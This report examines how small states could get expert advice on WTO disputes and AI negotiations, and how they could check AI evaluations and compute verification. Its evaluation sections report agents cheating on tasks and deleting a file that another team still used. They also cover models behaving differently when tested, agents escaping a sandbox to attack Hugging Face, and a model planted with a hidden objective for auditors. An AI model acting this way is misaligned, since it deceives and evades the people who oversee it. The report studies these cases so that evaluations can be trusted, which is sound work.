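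Their study of what governments did, *Does Legal Capacity Matter?* (Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer, 2008), is better evidence. It examined 1,321 antidumping investigations, in which a government considers extra duties on imports it thinks foreign companies are selling unfairly cheaply. Governments with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge such duties at the WTO. Their companies were also less likely to face an investigation, so having lawyers seems to have deterred some violations.

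*Does legal capacity matter?* (Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer, 2009) built an index of countries' legal capacity from questions about staff, experience and how ministries organise their work. It found that neither income per person nor the number of delegates in Geneva was strongly correlated with the index. Counting a country's delegates at AI meetings would probably be just as poor a guide to what they can judge.

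### What a member gets, and what it pays

The preamble to the centre's founding treaty states that developing countries have limited expertise in WTO law and little money to acquire it (reproduced in Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *The Agreement Establishing the Advisory Centre on WTO Law*, 2010). Governments signed the treaty in Seattle in 1999, and the centre opened in 2001.

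According to the ACWL's *Members*, 46 developing members can use its services, as can 43 least developed countries, which don't have to join or contribute to its endowment. Twelve rich countries are also members, and provide most of the money but may not use the services. The United States, Japan and France have not joined.

A developing country makes a single payment when it joins. In 2024 the centre nearly halved this payment, to 86,000 Swiss francs for middle-sized traders and 43,000 for small ones (ACWL 2024). Seven countries joined between December 2025 and March 2026, including Ghana, Barbados and Samoa.

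The Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL) gives legal advice for free. It charges by the hour for help in a dispute, and the ACWL's *Fees* sets a maximum for each stage.

| Client | Hourly rate (Swiss francs) | Maximum for consultations, panel and appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Least developed countries | 40 | 34,160 |
| Category C, such as Kenya or Peru | 162 | 138,348 |
| Category B, such as India or Egypt | 243 | 207,522 |
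| Category A, such as Hong Kong | 324 | 276,696 |

In every row, the maximum divided by the hourly rate is 854 hours, so a client never pays for more than that, however long the case takes. According to the Parliament of Fiji's *Review Report on the Agreement Establishing the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (2026), officials who wanted Fiji to join told parliament that private WTO lawyers charge 300 to 700 francs an hour and that a dispute costs 1 million to 2.5 million francs. Even at 700 francs an hour, a million francs would buy more than 1,400 hours. If the officials were right, the cap matters at least as much as the low rates. Hong Kong, for instance, pays the centre slightly more per hour than the cheapest private firm would charge.

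In Guzman and Simmons's inequality, the subsidy lowers the legal cost of a case (C) but not the political cost (P). Suppose a foreign duty costs a Category C country's exporters 300,000 francs a year, that removing it would save them that amount for five years, and that the country has a 60% chance of winning. The expected gain is 900,000 francs. The case is not worth bringing with private lawyers at a million francs, but with the centre at 138,348 francs the country can expect to come out about 760,000 francs ahead. If it also expects the defendant to cut aid worth more than that, it still won't bring the case.

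Trade disputes often depend on scientific or economic facts that lawyers cannot supply, so the centre has a fund that helps pay for outside scientists and economists. The fund covers half the cost for Category B countries, 70% for Category C and all of it for the least developed. According to the ACWL's *Technical Expertise Fund*, the donors have been Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway. A government can also use the fund before any dispute, when it only wants a legal opinion.

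The centre also trains officials. It runs a weekly course in Geneva and has brought 70 government lawyers from 37 countries to work alongside its own. Governments find it harder to keep such people than to train them. Fiji's director of trade, Deepika Singh, told the committee that the ministry had no specialised trade lawyers and that other employers tend to hire such lawyers away. An engineer trained to test frontier models would get far better job offers than a trade lawyer.

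### Sardines and batteries

Peru was one of the centre's first clients. A European regulation of 1989 reserved the name "sardines" on tins for *Sardina pilchardus*, a fish caught off Europe and North Africa. An international food standard allowed companies to sell Peru's related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*, as sardines if the label added a word such as "Pacific" or "Peruvian". Under WTO rules, a government must follow international standards unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. The European Community argued that its shoppers took "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*.

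The centre's lawyers helped Peru argue the case. They work in partnership with the client's officials, according to the ACWL's *Dispute Settlement*. They first write an opinion on the strengths and weaknesses of the case, then draft the submissions with the officials and speak at the hearings. Peru's evidence included a letter from the Consumers' Association, a British group that opposed the European rule. A Peruvian ministry working alone might not have thought to seek support from European consumer groups.

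The panel found for Peru in 2002, but it had made the European Community prove that the international standard would not work. On appeal, the Appellate Body ruled that Peru should have had to prove that the standard would work, but found that Peru's evidence was sufficient. In 2003 the Community changed its regulation, and Peruvian companies could sell their fish as sardines if the tin also gave the species' scientific name.

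In 2002 India put antidumping duties on car batteries and similar lead-acid batteries from Bangladesh. Under WTO rules, a government must drop an antidumping investigation if less than 3% of its imports of the product come from the country concerned, and Bangladesh said its share was below that. With the centre's help, Bangladesh asked India for consultations in January 2004. India removed the duties a year later, without the case reaching a panel. At today's rates, a least developed country pays the centre at most 5,880 francs for help with consultations.

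India had always known its own import figures, but in 2004 Bangladesh became able to show which rule India had broken and was visibly ready to go further. Few other least developed countries have followed its example. *Least Developed Countries in the WTO Dispute Settlement System* (Tania, 2015) found that they made up a fifth of the WTO's members but less than 1% of the participants in disputes.

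### Donors and opponents

The centre often works against the governments that pay for it. The ACWL's *WTO Disputes* has more than a dozen entries in which it helped a client against the European Union, several of whose members are donors. Australia became a member in 2011, and the centre later helped Honduras bring an unsuccessful case against Australia's law requiring plain packaging for cigarettes. Many health campaigners would have preferred Honduras to have no help, but the centre acts as a lawyer for its clients and does not choose only good causes.

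Several rules protect the centre from pressure. Rich members paid much of their contributions into an endowment, and a donor that leaves does not get its money back. According to the ACWL's *Organisational Structure*, rich countries nominate two of the six outside members of the board that appoints the director. Board members promise not to take instructions from any government. The centre may accept gifts from other sources, but only for purposes unrelated to disputes, such as training. The British National Audit Office checks the centre's accounts.

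Donors still have some influence. The members' assembly normally decides by consensus, but if it votes, a proposal needs the support of four-fifths of those voting. If all 58 members voted, the 46 developing members would fall one vote short, so the donors could block a proposal by voting together, though they could not pass one alone. Fiji's officials said that Britain and Germany had recently given about $1 million to keep the centre going, which suggests that the endowment does not cover all its costs.

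The ACWL's clients sometimes sue each other. *External Counsel* explains that the centre's staff normally help whichever side asked first, and that the centre provides the other with a lawyer from a list of outside firms and individuals. This has happened twice in disputes between Panama and Colombia. Fiji's officials cited Guatemala's victory over Peru, in a case about duties on farm products, as one of the centre's successes, without mentioning that the centre had also helped Peru through an outside lawyer.

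### What the centre changed

Bown and Rachel McCulloch concluded in *Developing Countries, Dispute Settlement, and the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (2010) that the centre had mainly helped countries that already used the dispute system and had brought in few new ones. The centre's own list supports this, since most of its early clients, including India, Thailand, Pakistan and Peru, had brought complaints before it opened. Bangladesh was an exception.

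Use of its free advice follows the same pattern. In 2025 the centre gave 201 legal opinions to 36 countries, eight of them least developed (ACWL 2026). About two-thirds of its developing members asked for an opinion, but fewer than one in five of the least developed countries did. Cost cannot be the reason, because the least developed countries pay nothing to join or for advice. An official has to notice a foreign regulation and suspect that it might be illegal before asking a lawyer about it.

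A lawyer also cannot make a powerful country obey a ruling. Antigua and Barbuda, with about 100,000 people, sued the United States over its ban on foreign online betting and won in 2005. When the United States kept its restrictions, arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending $21 million a year of protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property, but the United States still did not open its market. Fiji's officials credited the centre with this case, but the centre does not list it.

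Since December 2019, any country has been able to avoid a ruling easily. The United States had blocked appointments to the Appellate Body until too few judges remained to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a court with no judges, and the ruling does not take effect. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* calls this appealing "into the void". Danish and Kwa (2019) had warned in *Crisis at the WTO's Appellate Body (AB)* that the system would lose its means of enforcement. They wrote it for the South Centre, a Geneva research organisation that belongs to developing countries.

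In 2021, Pakistan, which the centre was defending, lost to the United Arab Emirates and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. The centre also helped Guatemala win a case against India's sugar subsidies in December 2021, and India blocked the ruling the next month with the same kind of appeal. Some governments have agreed to let arbitrators hear appeals between them until the Appellate Body is working again. Colombia, another client, used such arbitration in 2022 in a dispute with the European Union over frozen chips.

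Governments now file fewer WTO disputes than in the organisation's first ten years, when the average was about 35 a year. They filed 13 in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). The centre received one new request for help in a dispute in 2025. Demand for its opinions has held up better, with 158 in 2022, 180 in 2023, 228 in 2024 and 201 in 2025. If the centre had handled only litigation, the collapse of the court would have left it with little to do.

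### Advice while the text is still open

The rules are already fixed by the time a dispute begins, but the centre gives some advice earlier. In late 2023 much of it concerned preparations for a WTO ministerial conference, according to the ACWL. Singh recalled that when Fiji and Costa Rica were among the parties negotiating an agreement on climate change and trade, Costa Rica asked the centre whether the draft was compatible with WTO law and received pages of analysis. Fiji could not have asked, because it was not a member. The centre can tell a government whether a clause is legal, but an economist or a minister has to judge whether it serves the country's interests.

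Since about 2009, Legal Response International, a London charity, has given free legal advice to delegates from poor and climate-vulnerable countries during climate talks. A delegate can send it a question about a draft paragraph, and a volunteer from a law firm or university writes the answer, sometimes within hours. The small island states had more extensive help in the 1990s, when lawyers from another London organisation, the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, advised their alliance throughout the negotiations. In 1994 the alliance proposed the first draft of a protocol with binding emissions cuts, three years before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted.

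Foreign lawyers who draft a delegation's proposals can end up shaping its position, especially if no ministry at home has worked one out. Those who volunteer can also leave, and their employers may have clients with an interest in the outcome. A centre established by treaty, with an endowment and rules on conflicts of interest, takes longer to set up but is easier for a government to rely on.

Governments are now setting up a second centre of this type, for investment disputes. In 2024 they approved its statute at UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law. The first meeting on getting it running took place in Bangkok that December, according to Wolters Kluwer's *2024 in Review*. UNCITRAL's budget estimates for the new centre draw on the WTO centre's budget and fees. UNCITRAL's draft financing rule would let the new centre take donations from almost anyone, provided it reports them every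 year and they create no conflict of interest.

Such a centre could have helped Pakistan when the Swiss inspection company brought its claim in 2001. Pakistan needed a lawyer even more when it signed the treaty, but the budget estimates describe the new centre's task as helping states handle disputes.

### An adviser for AI talks

Current UN proposals on AI would pay for training and equipment more than for advisers. In February 2026 Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. According to a policy brief from the South Centre, the money would go to digital skills, data, affordable computing power and AI projects in developing countries. In an earlier report, Guterres suggested that the fund should secure a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country, which would also include access to models and a national strategy. In July he said he would soon present further proposals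 to help countries build capacity.

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) supported the fund. It also called for institutions able to test, evaluate and verify AI systems, and for developing countries to have a real part in setting safety standards. Building such institutions takes years, but a delegation could hire an adviser much sooner, which matters because Guterres wants governments to agree on a framework by late 2027.

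A similar centre for AI would cost little compared with the Global Fund. Before the WTO centre could open, its founders needed pledges of just over $6 million for the endowment and a similar sum for the first five annual budgets. One per cent of the Global Fund would be $30 million, more than twice those pledges combined, though prices have risen since 1999 and AI engineers earn more than trade lawyers.

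Some of the WTO centre's rules would carry over easily to an AI centre, which could give free opinions on draft clauses, refuse money from AI companies, and keep a list of outside experts for clients with opposing interests. For example, a country that hosts foreign data centres might want light inspections, while its neighbour might want strict ones. Finding the experts would be harder than in trade, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The White House removed the head of its own testing body over such a connection.

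Evidence would also be a bigger problem than it is in trade. A WTO lawyer can work mostly from published rules and the client's own records, but an adviser on AI, however skilled, would often need test results that only the developer holds. The agreement itself would have to allow states to show confidential files to their advisers. Scientists would also have to be on the staff from the start. The centre brings them into trade disputes when the facts require it, but in AI even the wording of a limit on computation is a technical question.

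Small delegations may turn to AI models for some of this help. A leading model can explain a draft clause in any major language within minutes, and it costs far less than a lawyer. For a ministry that does not know what to ask, an explanation of the basics may be more useful than a formal opinion, and could prepare an official to ask a human adviser better questions.

A delegation using an American or Chinese model would often be relying on the other side's product for advice on what to demand in the negotiations. The company could learn the delegation's position from its questions, and the company's government might be able to obtain those questions. The model might also be biased towards its maker's view of regulation, even if nobody intended that. The South Centre warned in its statement that developing countries risk entrenching their dependence on foreign AI, and it recommended open-source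 AI partly to avoid reliance on a single supplier. Running a downloaded model on the ministry's own computers would keep the questions private but would not remove any bias already in the model.

A delegation could reduce that risk by putting the same question to an American and a Chinese model and taking any disagreement to a human expert. It could also test the models by mixing in questions whose answers its advisers already know. Neither precaution would catch errors that both models make, and there may be many of these, since developers train the models on much of the same text.

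## AI evaluations and the states that cannot run them

Any adviser to a delegation, whether a person or an AI, has to work from test results, and most governments rely on others to run the tests. Testers make dozens of choices in producing a published score. Some can change the score by a third or more, and few appear in the summary a minister receives.

### From a question to a score

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR publishes the code and raw data behind it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and few other testers do the same.

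An evaluation starts from a question about risk. METR's is roughly whether a model could do long technical tasks without human help. A state that relies on METR's results has to accept that this is the question worth asking. A government worried about mobile-money fraud learns little from an estimate that a model can complete technical tasks that would take a person twelve hours.

The testers then choose tasks. In March, METR (2026) was using about 230 tasks in some 80 families, ranging from one second of human work to more than 20 hours. It timed people doing the tasks, and where nobody had tried or succeeded, a researcher estimated the time. METR calculated that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private, so outsiders have to trust that these are fair and that the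 people METR timed were competent.

Testing a closed model means sending tasks to the company's computers, and the company decides which version answers. Methods for proving which model runs on a chip are still experimental. METR also needs to know whether the model saw any of the tasks in training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set of tasks but only 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspected that the difference came from a few optimisation tasks that suit this model. That is plausible, but the claim about training relies on Anthropic's own statement.

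On its own, a model only writes text, so testers connect it to software that lets it run programs. They also write its instructions and limit how many tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, it can use. If they do this badly, a capable model looks weak. Specialists call getting a model's best performance "elicitation". A reader who sees a low score for a dangerous skill has to trust that the testers tried hard to get a high one.

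METR typically gives a model eight attempts at each task. If a model fails all eight attempts at a dangerous task, testers cannot confidently rule out a success rate of nearly a third, because a model that succeeds 31% of the time would still fail all eight about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). After 100 failures in a row, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 3%. A criminal who could make 100 attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

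Grading is simple when a program can check the answer, but a model may reach the right answer by cheating, for example by finding the solution online, and readers of the score depend on the grader to notice. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, looked for cheating in transcripts, the records of everything a model did during a test. People confirmed each case that an automated tool found, but NIST warned that the tool could have missed others. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, treats its own cheating figures as lower bounds for the same reason.

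To turn passes and failures into a horizon, METR fits a curve to them:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is an illustrative 0.6, the model succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks and at 80% of tasks lasting about 71 minutes, so a newspaper could correctly report either 12 hours or 71 minutes.

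METR's margins of error are also large, often reaching a factor of two in both directions, mainly because 230 tasks are few for such a wide range. In March METR corrected a mistake in its method, which outsiders learned of because METR announced it. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Experts disagree publicly about how to interpret AI evaluations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Work inside a company is messier than a test, so both estimates may be accurate measures of different things, but a delegation that has seen only one of them has no way to know that.

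### Tests that leak, run out or mislead

The United Nations panel listed several problems with testing besides the companies' control over it. One is that answers to public tests can leak into training data, so that a model can reproduce a solution without working it out. Test developers increasingly keep their questions private for this reason, which makes the tests harder for outsiders to judge.

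Tests also saturate, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. The top score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. The top score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. If a treaty had used either test to set its warning threshold, the parties would by now be negotiating a replacement.

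Models may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. One response the UN panel describes is to keep measuring models after release, through incident reports and usage data. A state without a frontier lab can contribute to this by recording how models affect its own citizens.

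Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In January METR (2026) had found relatively few tasks in its older set that the newest models could not do. Replacing the tasks that models can now do takes a lot of labour. Three people each attempting 20 tasks of 27 hours would need 1,620 hours, about a year's work for one person, before anyone tested a model.

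Tests of many important abilities also have no answer that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are some evidence against AI soon replacing human testers, but they depend on the judgment of METR's staff, and another team might judge differently.

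METR's November update covers only public models. The same month, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. An agreement that relied on published scores would therefore not cover the models that most worry the companies' staff.

### Ten institutes and three exercises

The closest thing to a common testing body is a network of government institutes founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Counting every EU country, 35 of the UN's 193 members have some representation in it. China, India and all the countries of Latin America and the Middle East have none, and Kenya is the only African member.

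The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety" and describes the members' joint work, which is on methods.

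They have run three joint testing exercises.

| Published | Leaders | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | A pilot on one open-weight model from Meta, covering general knowledge, invented answers and languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Whether models that follow safety rules in English also follow them in other languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain, Japan | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking |

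The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in the other two exercises. This means that neither of the two countries with nearly all the frontier labs took part in the largest exercise.

Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia joined the leaders of the language exercise. Even Australia, a rich member, relied on researchers from five outside organisations for part of its expertise, according to its Department of Industry in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

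The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. In *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the Australian department said the aim was to improve methods, not rank models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the results. Singapore ran the part on fraud and leaks, which used about 1,500 tasks, 1,200 simulated tools and nine languages. France and Kenya wrote new tasks. Six members translated material and then graded what the models did.

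In English, the agents behaved safely in about 40% of runs, slightly better than the average across languages, though English did worse than other languages in some categories. The best rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, whereas rates in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation reached about 99%. The exercises used different models and topics, but a government that had read only the conversation results would have greatly overestimated how safely agents behave.

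An AI model judged each run, and people checked its verdicts. One judge model disagreed with the people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages the judges were more lenient. If people had rated 40 of 100 runs safe and a judge had disagreed on 23, always by being more lenient, it would have rated 63 safe. Most large evaluations now use AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive.

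Teams from Britain, the EU and Australia ran the hacking tests. They agreed on ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's choices more random, lowered one model's accuracy and left the other's almost unchanged. When the teams read the transcripts, they found that the models had hit faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The published success rates may therefore be too low, which nobody could have known from the scores alone.

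UK AISI's summary identifies the models only by letter and omits who paid for the computing. Kenya has no frontier lab, but it wrote tasks, translated them into Kiswahili, graded the answers and helped analyse the hacking transcripts, none of which required a large data centre. The exercise also covered Hindi, Telugu and Farsi, although neither India nor Iran took part.

### What the members have agreed, and who objects

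UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists what the network's members agree on. Testers should state what an evaluation is for, explain their methods so that others can repeat them, report uncertainty, check transcripts, and consider different languages and cultures. They should also make the main findings clear to non-specialists, which would help a small ministry more than the other recommendations would. The members had not settled how much detail to publish, how flexible a report template should be, or whether every test needs an explicit theory of how the measured ability leads to harm.

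They met again in Seoul in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which is for outside evaluators and covers choosing tests, making scores comparable, elicitation and keeping logs. Individual institutes also took up the open questions. Canada's argued for maximum transparency, except for details such as weapons-related questions and ways around safeguards. France's gave advice for testers with little money, which even a ministry with two engineers could follow. It advised them to ask first what decision the result will inform, then run a light test and go deeper only if it shows something.

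None of these documents obliges a company to open a model to anyone, and an outsider may doubt that the network is neutral. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI founded the network and will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in it, and that CAISI's participation aims to "counter authoritarian influence". Every member has interests, and the Americans were open about theirs, but a Chinese official is unlikely to see these statements as an invitation to join.

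In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests. Dong wrote that access to Anthropic's Mythos model followed geopolitical camps more than safety records. But Dong also accepted that an open safety pledge without outside verification gives Washington little reassurance, and proposed tests that third parties can repeat. Chinese companies have made such testing of their own models easier by releasing the weights of many of them, which American institutes can test without asking anyone in China.

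### A model that everyone can download

A state outside the network cannot check a score for a model it cannot access, but it can check the testers' work by repeating their published tests on an open-weight model. The teams can confirm that they have the same model by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If Kenya, Brazil and Britain then run the same test and get 20%, 22% and 60%, at least one of them has done something different, and they can compare settings to find the difference. Because each team has its own copy, the company cannot swap the model partway through or cut off a team's access.

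The computing costs of evaluations are modest. Cybench, one of the two hacking tests in the network's exercise, has 40 tasks. At ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a full run uses at most a billion tokens. If a million tokens cost $5, the run would cost $5,000, probably less than a month's pay for the engineer who reads the results. Containing the agents could cost more. According to Dong, UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents during its cyber tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents in another hacking test escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A new institute would therefore do better to begin with tasks such as fraud in a simulated office than with hacking.

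Testing open-weight models would show which teams' methods to trust when those teams report on a closed model, though it would not show that the closed model is safe. Open-weight models are not the strongest ones, so a state that practises on them could become expert at testing for last year's risks. The UN panel also pointed out that the producer of an open-weight model cannot see or stop anyone who removes its safeguards, but testing a model that is already public adds no new danger.

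### Secret questions, second teams and open records

A group of states could write test questions and keep them secret, each holding its own share. A developer could not then train on the whole set, and no single state could slant it. The main burden is the time of subject experts, who must keep writing new questions because a question is no longer safe to reuse once it has been sent to a company's computers. Pooling questions also makes it easier to detect leaks. Suppose a model passes 80% of 100 public questions but only 60% of 100 secret ones of similar difficulty. The difference is about three times the typical chance error, which suggests that public answers leaked. With 20 questions of each type, it is only 1.4 times the typical error and could easily be luck. Five states with 20 secret questions each could therefore detect a difference that no one of them could distinguish from chance.

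Developers would object that they cannot answer a charge based on questions they have never seen, and a hostile state might write unfair ones. The states could address this by publishing a checksum of each question before the test and the question itself afterwards. Anyone could then confirm that nobody had changed the question and judge whether it was fair.

Questions in local languages suit this arrangement because fewer people can write them and they are less likely to be in the training data. Native speakers have to write and grade them, and some practical decisions are awkward, such as whether to translate the names of an agent's tools. The network found no uniform English advantage. This is a reason to test each language, because nobody could have predicted which categories would be worse in which.

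Repeating an analysis is cheaper still when the data are public, and a statistician in any ministry could do it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed METR's horizons for 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the times recorded for humans. The estimated speed of progress barely changed in any version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The pseudonymous author used AI for nearly all the code.

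Reanalysis cannot find errors in the original data, and a third analyst of the same data adds no more than a third tester who shares files with the others. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias, and asked METR for the data. A second team that runs the model on its own tasks gives better evidence but costs more. METR has accepted access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is also a partner of UK AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so if METR, UK AISI and the Office agree about a model, they may be relying on some of the same work.

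Publishing the transcripts would let others look for cheating and for faults like those in the network's test computers. Someone has to read them, though AI models can now do much of the initial review. Testers object that transcripts reveal the test questions and sometimes how to carry out an attack. They could publish transcripts from harmless tasks and let institutes from several countries read the rest under confidentiality rules. This is close to the selective disclosure that Canada's institute recommends. Other states would still have to trust these institutes, but would not depend on a single one.

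### Testing the testers

An organiser could run proficiency tests for AI testers, as the OPCW does for chemical laboratories. It could train an open-weight model to misbehave in a particular way, send it to each institute along with a normal one, and ask what is wrong.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a test in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave it to four teams without telling them the goal. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. One trial with four teams proves little about which skills matter, but it shows that an organiser can run such a test and that some competent people fail it.

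An international round would need an organiser that the participants trust, a new flaw each time, and a few months of work to plant it. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that training produces by accident, so a pass would not guarantee that an institute can find accidental flaws, though a fail would still be informative. A government with no testers of its own could use the published list of passes to decide whose reports to read, and institutes in poorer countries could earn a reputation that does not depend on their budgets.

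### Access that someone can withdraw

How much testers can learn about a closed model depends on what the company lets them do.

| What the company allows | What testers can do with it | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer access | Run their own tests on the released model | That every customer gets the same version |
| A version without safeguards | Measure what a person could do after defeating the safeguards | That the version is otherwise the same |
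| The model's reasoning and internal activity | Look for deception that its answers do not show | That the records are complete |
| Staff, documents and internal data | Check the company's own claims about its models | That the company has shown everything relevant |

In its 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR relied partly on OpenAI's own answers to an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading.

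METR had much more access to Anthropic in October 2026, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the evidence it could and could not discuss. A foreign government reading the report therefore knows METR's conclusions and what evidence is missing, which is better than not knowing about the redactions, but it still cannot check the reasoning.

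Companies would resist giving deeper access to 193 governments because it takes staff time and raises the risk of theft, and some of those governments have intelligence services that would want a copy of the model. Instead, a joint team that includes members from states with no frontier lab could work inside the company. They would see what METR sees, and could at least tell their own governments whether the redactions hid anything important.

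Governments, as well as companies, can cut off foreign evaluators' access to a model. In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. Any foreign institute that was testing either model had to stop, whatever it had agreed with Anthropic. A government may have good reasons for such an order, and a treaty could hardly forbid it. But a treaty could require notice to testers and let a joint team finish its work on a secured copy. Otherwise, a state could test an American model only as long as the US government allowed it, and a closed Chinese model only as long as the Chinese government did.

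### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an American security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, Faisal reports, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

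| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Chance cannot explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, but it could explain smaller differences. This matters if a state without testers copies these numbers into a draft agreement. Faisal gives the margin for Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%. If a treaty barred any agent that cheats in more than 5% of runs, Opus 5.5 would pass on its average but might well fail if Gray Swan ran the test again.

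Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is building 12 more tests with Nvidia, whose own models it ranks. This does not show that the scores are biased. Nvidia's models did poorly on the cheating test, according to a Ukrainian report by InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). That result suggests Gray Swan did not favour its partner. Gray Swan publishes its data for free but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Readers can therefore check its calculations but not whether a scenario is fair or what counts as cheating.

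The choice of test also changes the ranking. On a benchmark that measures whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack an agent, Google's newest models were among the strongest. A ministry that plans to let agents process benefit claims might care more about hijacking than about cheating.

Four of the ranked models have open weights, so a state could test Gray Swan's work before relying on it by asking for the scenarios in confidence and running them on one of those models. Five attempts at each of 25 scenarios would give it 125 runs. If the published rate were 30%, chance alone could easily produce a result anywhere from about 22% to 38%, and the range would be wider if attempts at the same scenario tended to turn out alike. A result of 60% would mean that the state or Gray Swan had made a mistake. If Gray Swan declined to share the scenarios, the state could write its own, but it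 could not tell whether a different score came from the model or the questions.

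## Compute verification and the states that do not make the chips

A test score describes a model that already exists, so governments that want to limit what companies train next need evidence about the training itself. Most proposals would get it from the chips. A state that makes no AI chips and owns few can check part of this evidence without anyone's permission, but for the rest it depends on data centre owners and whoever builds the monitoring equipment.

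### Why agreements would target chips

Training a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, while chips take up space, use electricity and come from very few factories. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) therefore argues that states can place verifiable controls on chips more easily than on data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that governments can restrict access to advanced chips and use the number of operations in training as a measurable proxy for a model's abilities.

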